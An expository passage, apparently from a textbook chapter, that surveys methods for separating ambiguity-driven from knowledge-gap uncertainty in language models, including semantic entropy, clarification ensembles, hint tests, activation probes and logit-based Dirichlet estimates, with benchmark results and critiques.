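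## Separating the two parts in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each step is therefore an ordinary classification problem. But users care about the whole answer, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

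*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the series The Office end?" Suppose a model answers 2003 half of the time and 2013 the other half. The British series ended in 2003 and the American one in 2013, so the model may know both dates but not which series the user means. Suppose someone then asks when a little-known village church burned down, and the model answers 1871 half of the time and 1873 the other half because it is guessing. The entropy over answers is 1 bit for both questions, but asking the user which series they meant would settle the first, while the second requires looking up the date.

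A question can also be clear and have several right answers. If a model asked to name one princess in the film *Frozen* says "Elsa" half the time and "Anna" half the time, the entropy is again 1 bit, but the question needs no clarification and there is no missing fact to look up.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids counting differences in wording as uncertainty. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten answers about *The Office* are all worded differently, but six mean 2013 and four mean 2003. The entropy is 3.32 bits over the wordings and 0.97 bits over the meanings.

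Grouping answers by meaning gives a better estimate of total uncertainty but doesn't split it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, tested semantic entropy with GPT-3.5. On school mathematics problems, semantic entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 88.2% of the time. It was higher for a random ambiguous question than for a random clear one only 54.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

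Semantic entropy also misses mistakes that a model repeats every time. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods share this fault because they measure whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes comparing several language models of similar size and treating any disagreement between them, beyond the disagreement within each one, as epistemic uncertainty. This can expose an error that one model makes consistently, but not an error that all of them share.

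### Clarifying the question

Hou and colleagues vary the question instead of the model:

1. A language model writes several clarifications, such as "the American series" and "the British series".
2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times.
3. One applies the entropy split to the answers, with clarifications in the place of models.

The result is

total entropy = mutual information + average entropy after clarification

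Mutual information counts as epistemic in an ensemble, but here it measures disagreement between readings of the question, so it counts as aleatoric, and the entropy left after clarification counts as epistemic. If the model answers each clarified *Office* question with certainty, the mutual information is 1 bit and no entropy remains. For the church question, the clarifications only reword the question and the answers stay evenly split, so the mutual information is zero and the full 1 bit of entropy is epistemic.

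The *Frozen* question wrongly gets the same result as the church question. Hou and colleagues assume that aleatoric uncertainty comes only from ambiguity in the input, and they acknowledge that their epistemic term differs from the usual definition.

They tested the method on AmbigQA, a set of Google search questions labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. The aleatoric estimate scored 71.7 at detecting ambiguity with clarifications from GPT-4 and 89.8 with clarifications from the dataset's annotators, so finding the ambiguity is a large part of the difficulty. An ensemble made by giving the model different sets of worked examples scored only 53.6.

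Nahum and colleagues argue that the answers in step 2 are often unnecessary and sometimes misleading. If each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share it, the mutual information equals the entropy over the readings, which can be computed without any answers. Otherwise, gaps in the model's knowledge can distort the aleatoric estimate. A model that has learned only about the American series may answer 2013 to both clarified questions, which makes the original question look unambiguous. A model that is sensitive to phrasing may answer two rewordings of a clear question differently, which makes that question look ambiguous.

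One method generates clarifications of a question without going on to answer it, groups the clarifications that have the same meaning, and takes the entropy over the groups. A language model can also estimate how likely each reading is. For example, a user who asks "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" probably means the American bill, not the Canadian one. Averaged over three sets of questions, the best version of the method scored 63.3 at detecting ambiguity, compared with 60.9 for methods that use answers, and produced between a twenty-sixth and a quarter as much text.

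The saving is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, and the method gives up the chance to use answers to check whether an ambiguity matters. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the height of the tip or of the highest occupied floor. If the same building is tallest by both measures, there is no need to interrupt the user. Nahum and colleagues reply that the difference could still matter later in the conversation.

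### Testing whether a hint changes the answer

The idea behind the pair predictions described earlier also applies to a trained language model. One can put an answer into the prompt and check whether the model's own answers change. A model that has learned about both princesses should keep naming both, while a model that is guessing the date of a fire may switch to the year given in the prompt.

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues used this idea to build a measure of epistemic uncertainty called iterative prompting, which repeats earlier answers in the prompt. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues object in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025) that the measure relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models react to misleading context.

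Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) developed a version for single tokens in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. For the unfinished sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in", the method builds a separate prompt for each of the model's most probable next tokens. Each prompt contains a document with the sentence completed by that token, which serves as a hint, followed by a new document that begins with the unfinished sentence. The method then measures the entropy of the model's next prediction. If at least one hint makes the entropy very low, the method labels the uncertainty epistemic. The shorter prompt "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so a hint should lower the entropy less.

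They first tested the idea on a small model trained on artificial questions. Some had a fixed answer, and others had a new random answer each time. The model copied both correct and incorrect hints for the questions with fixed answers, but hints did not affect its answers to the others. A change in the answer after a hint can therefore show that the model doesn't know the answer, but not whether the hint is true.

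Real text has no such known answers, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, they called the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the hints identified these tokens with a score of 68 to 71, compared with 52 to 56 for the model's entropy. For the Pythia models, the hints scored 53 or 54, no better than entropy.

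### Probing a small model's activations

Ahdritz and colleagues got much better results by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the small model's internal activations whether the larger model would be certain. They used only tokens for which the small model's entropy was within a narrow range. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could otherwise score well by estimating only the small model's entropy.

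With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, a linear probe scored 93 on new Wikipedia articles, while the small model's entropy scored 54. Without retraining, the probe scored 79 on code and 88 on posts from question-and-answer forums. The small model's activations thus contain information about which gaps a larger model could fill, and this information is not specific to one kind of text.

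The main test was easier than real use, however, because it left out tokens for which the larger model was only moderately certain. Including them reduced the probe's accuracy from about 85% to about 75%. The labels also treat everything the larger model hasn't learned as noise. If neither model has learned when the church burned down, the method classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric.

### Logits as evidence

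In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid both sampling and extra training by treating the logits as evidence for a Dirichlet distribution. They argue that softmax discards information about how much evidence the model has. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president, the most probable name had a probability of only 0.377, although the model could have named many presidents correctly. A model that has seen three examples with three different answers may also give the same probabilities as one that has seen 3,000 examples.

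Their method, LogTokU, takes the K tokens with the largest logits and uses each logit as a parameter α_k. The aleatoric estimate is the expected entropy of the resulting Dirichlet distribution. The epistemic estimate is

K / Σ_k (α_k + 1)

This is the usual formula for vacuity if the logits are treated as evidence and the prior weight is K. The aleatoric estimate does not add 1 to the logits, so the two estimates come from different Dirichlet distributions.

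Ma and colleagues multiplied the two estimates to find unreliable tokens in answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their method, LogTokU, detected wrong answers 2.4 to 7.5 points better than the best alternative on each of six LLaMA models. They also used the epistemic estimate alone to decide when a model should name a second emotion in a tweet. This beat entropy and probability on all six models, by 11 points on one of them.

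But adding the same constant to every logit changes the epistemic estimate without changing the probabilities. Logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, while the epistemic estimate is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that training still controls the scale of the logits. They rewrite the ordinary loss as an evidential loss plus terms that constrain the logits. However, these parts still add up to the ordinary loss, which stays the same when a constant is added to every logit, so any resulting change in one part is cancelled by the others.

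The gradient leads to the same conclusion. If the first token is correct, the loss pushes its logit up and the other down with equal strength, 0.12, so it doesn't directly push their sum. The sum can still change because all the logits depend on shared weights, but nothing makes it a count of examples. Even a real evidential loss would not fix this, since such losses don't teach a network how much data it has seen.

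Using raw logits as parameters also changes the prediction. The mean of Dirichlet(20, 18) is (0.53, 0.47), while the model predicts (0.88, 0.12). The exponential version described by Hayta and colleagues avoids this mismatch but also leaves the total strength arbitrary.

One possible reason LogTokU works is that large logits indicate how much higher the leading candidates score than the rest of the vocabulary. This would help detect errors and distinguish cases with several good candidates from cases with only poor ones, even if it didn't measure evidence.

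*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to models whose logits are hidden. It trains a second model to reproduce their responses and uses that model's logits, so the scale depends on the second model. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) has a firmer basis because it trains a language model with a Dirichlet output to match a teacher's predictive distribution, as in the distillation methods described earlier.

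### Tests with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues tested whether estimates of epistemic uncertainty still work when a question has more than one right answer. They define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, and calculating it requires the true probability of each answer. To estimate these probabilities, they counted how often each answer appears in Wikipedia together with the subject of the question. For the princesses in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so they set the probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

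The table shows the probability, in per cent, that a method correctly ranks two questions by excess risk. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. TriviaQA contains questions with a single accepted answer.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 73–91 | 52–59 | 57–67 |
| Iterative prompting | 69–90 | 53–60 | 56–66 |
| Neural probe on activations | 69–80 | 56–64 | 61–62 |
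| Mutual information between three models | 85–87 | 50–51 | 58–60 |

When a question has only one right answer, high entropy implies high excess risk. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the right one gets at most 0.5, so the excess risk is at least 1 bit. But if both answers are equally good, the same prediction could have no excess risk. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the predicted probabilities alone can distinguish these cases.

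Larger models made the problem worse. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy improved from 78 to 93 on TriviaQA but fell from 69 to 52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues' explanation is that small models often don't know any of the answers, so their high entropy does come from ignorance.

Their definition gives a model that names Elsa 99% of the time an excess risk of about 0.88 nats, even though its answer is always right. This particularly matters for chat models, because their entropy fell to zero on most of the questions. Some of the poor scores may therefore come from penalising models for not reproducing the proportions on Wikipedia.

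*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this difficulty by accepting any valid answer. Its 539 questions each come in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one so vague that the model should ask for clarification. The scores below are averaged over five models and measure how well each method identifies unacceptable responses, from 0 for random to 1 for ideal.

| Method | Single answer | Several answers | Single-answer and vague questions mixed |
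|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when questions had several answers or were vague, though they remained better than random. But for one of the models, 7 of the 16 methods scored slightly higher on questions with several answers. A limited test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same overall decline.

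The two difficulties bias the uncertainty estimates in opposite directions. When a question has several valid answers, the probability is spread across them and a correct response looks uncertain. Vague questions tend to make the estimates too low, because models almost never asked for clarification and usually settled on one reading and repeated it. The even split between 2003 and 2013 in the *Office* example may therefore be a favorable case, since it reveals the ambiguity. A model that always answers 2013 has zero entropy, which hides the ambiguity unless someone looks for other readings of the question.

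### Uncertainty in a conversation

An agent that talks to users and looks things up can learn more before it answers. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that one number for aleatoric uncertainty and one for epistemic uncertainty are too limited for this setting. As the earlier chatbot example showed, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on whether the agent will ask another question.

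They propose three directions for research. One is uncertainty from underspecified requests, which may leave out facts or even the task itself. If someone pastes in a German paragraph without instructions, they may want a translation or a summary, and the model's uncertainty about its next word mixes the two tasks:

P(y | x) = Σ_t P(y | t) P(t | x)

where x is the conversation, t is a possible task and y is the next word. More training can't remove this uncertainty, because the missing information is in the user's head.

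Another direction is choosing follow-up questions. A follow-up question only has to improve the current answer, whereas active learning picks examples that will improve the model in general. The agent also has to consider whether the user can answer and how many questions they will tolerate. The last direction is describing uncertainty in words. "2013 for the American series, 2003 for the British one" is more useful than "2013, 50% confident".

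Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" still help in training, especially for choosing which data to collect, and that numbers are better when another program has to act on the result. An agent also needs some version of the distinction to choose between asking the user and searching for the answer. It can choose by estimating how much each action would reduce its uncertainty, without first classifying that uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic.

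Few experiments have tested this in realistic conversations. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) notes that most research still concerns single questions and answers. It calls for methods that track uncertainty through a whole interaction, and for more detailed benchmarks for testing them.
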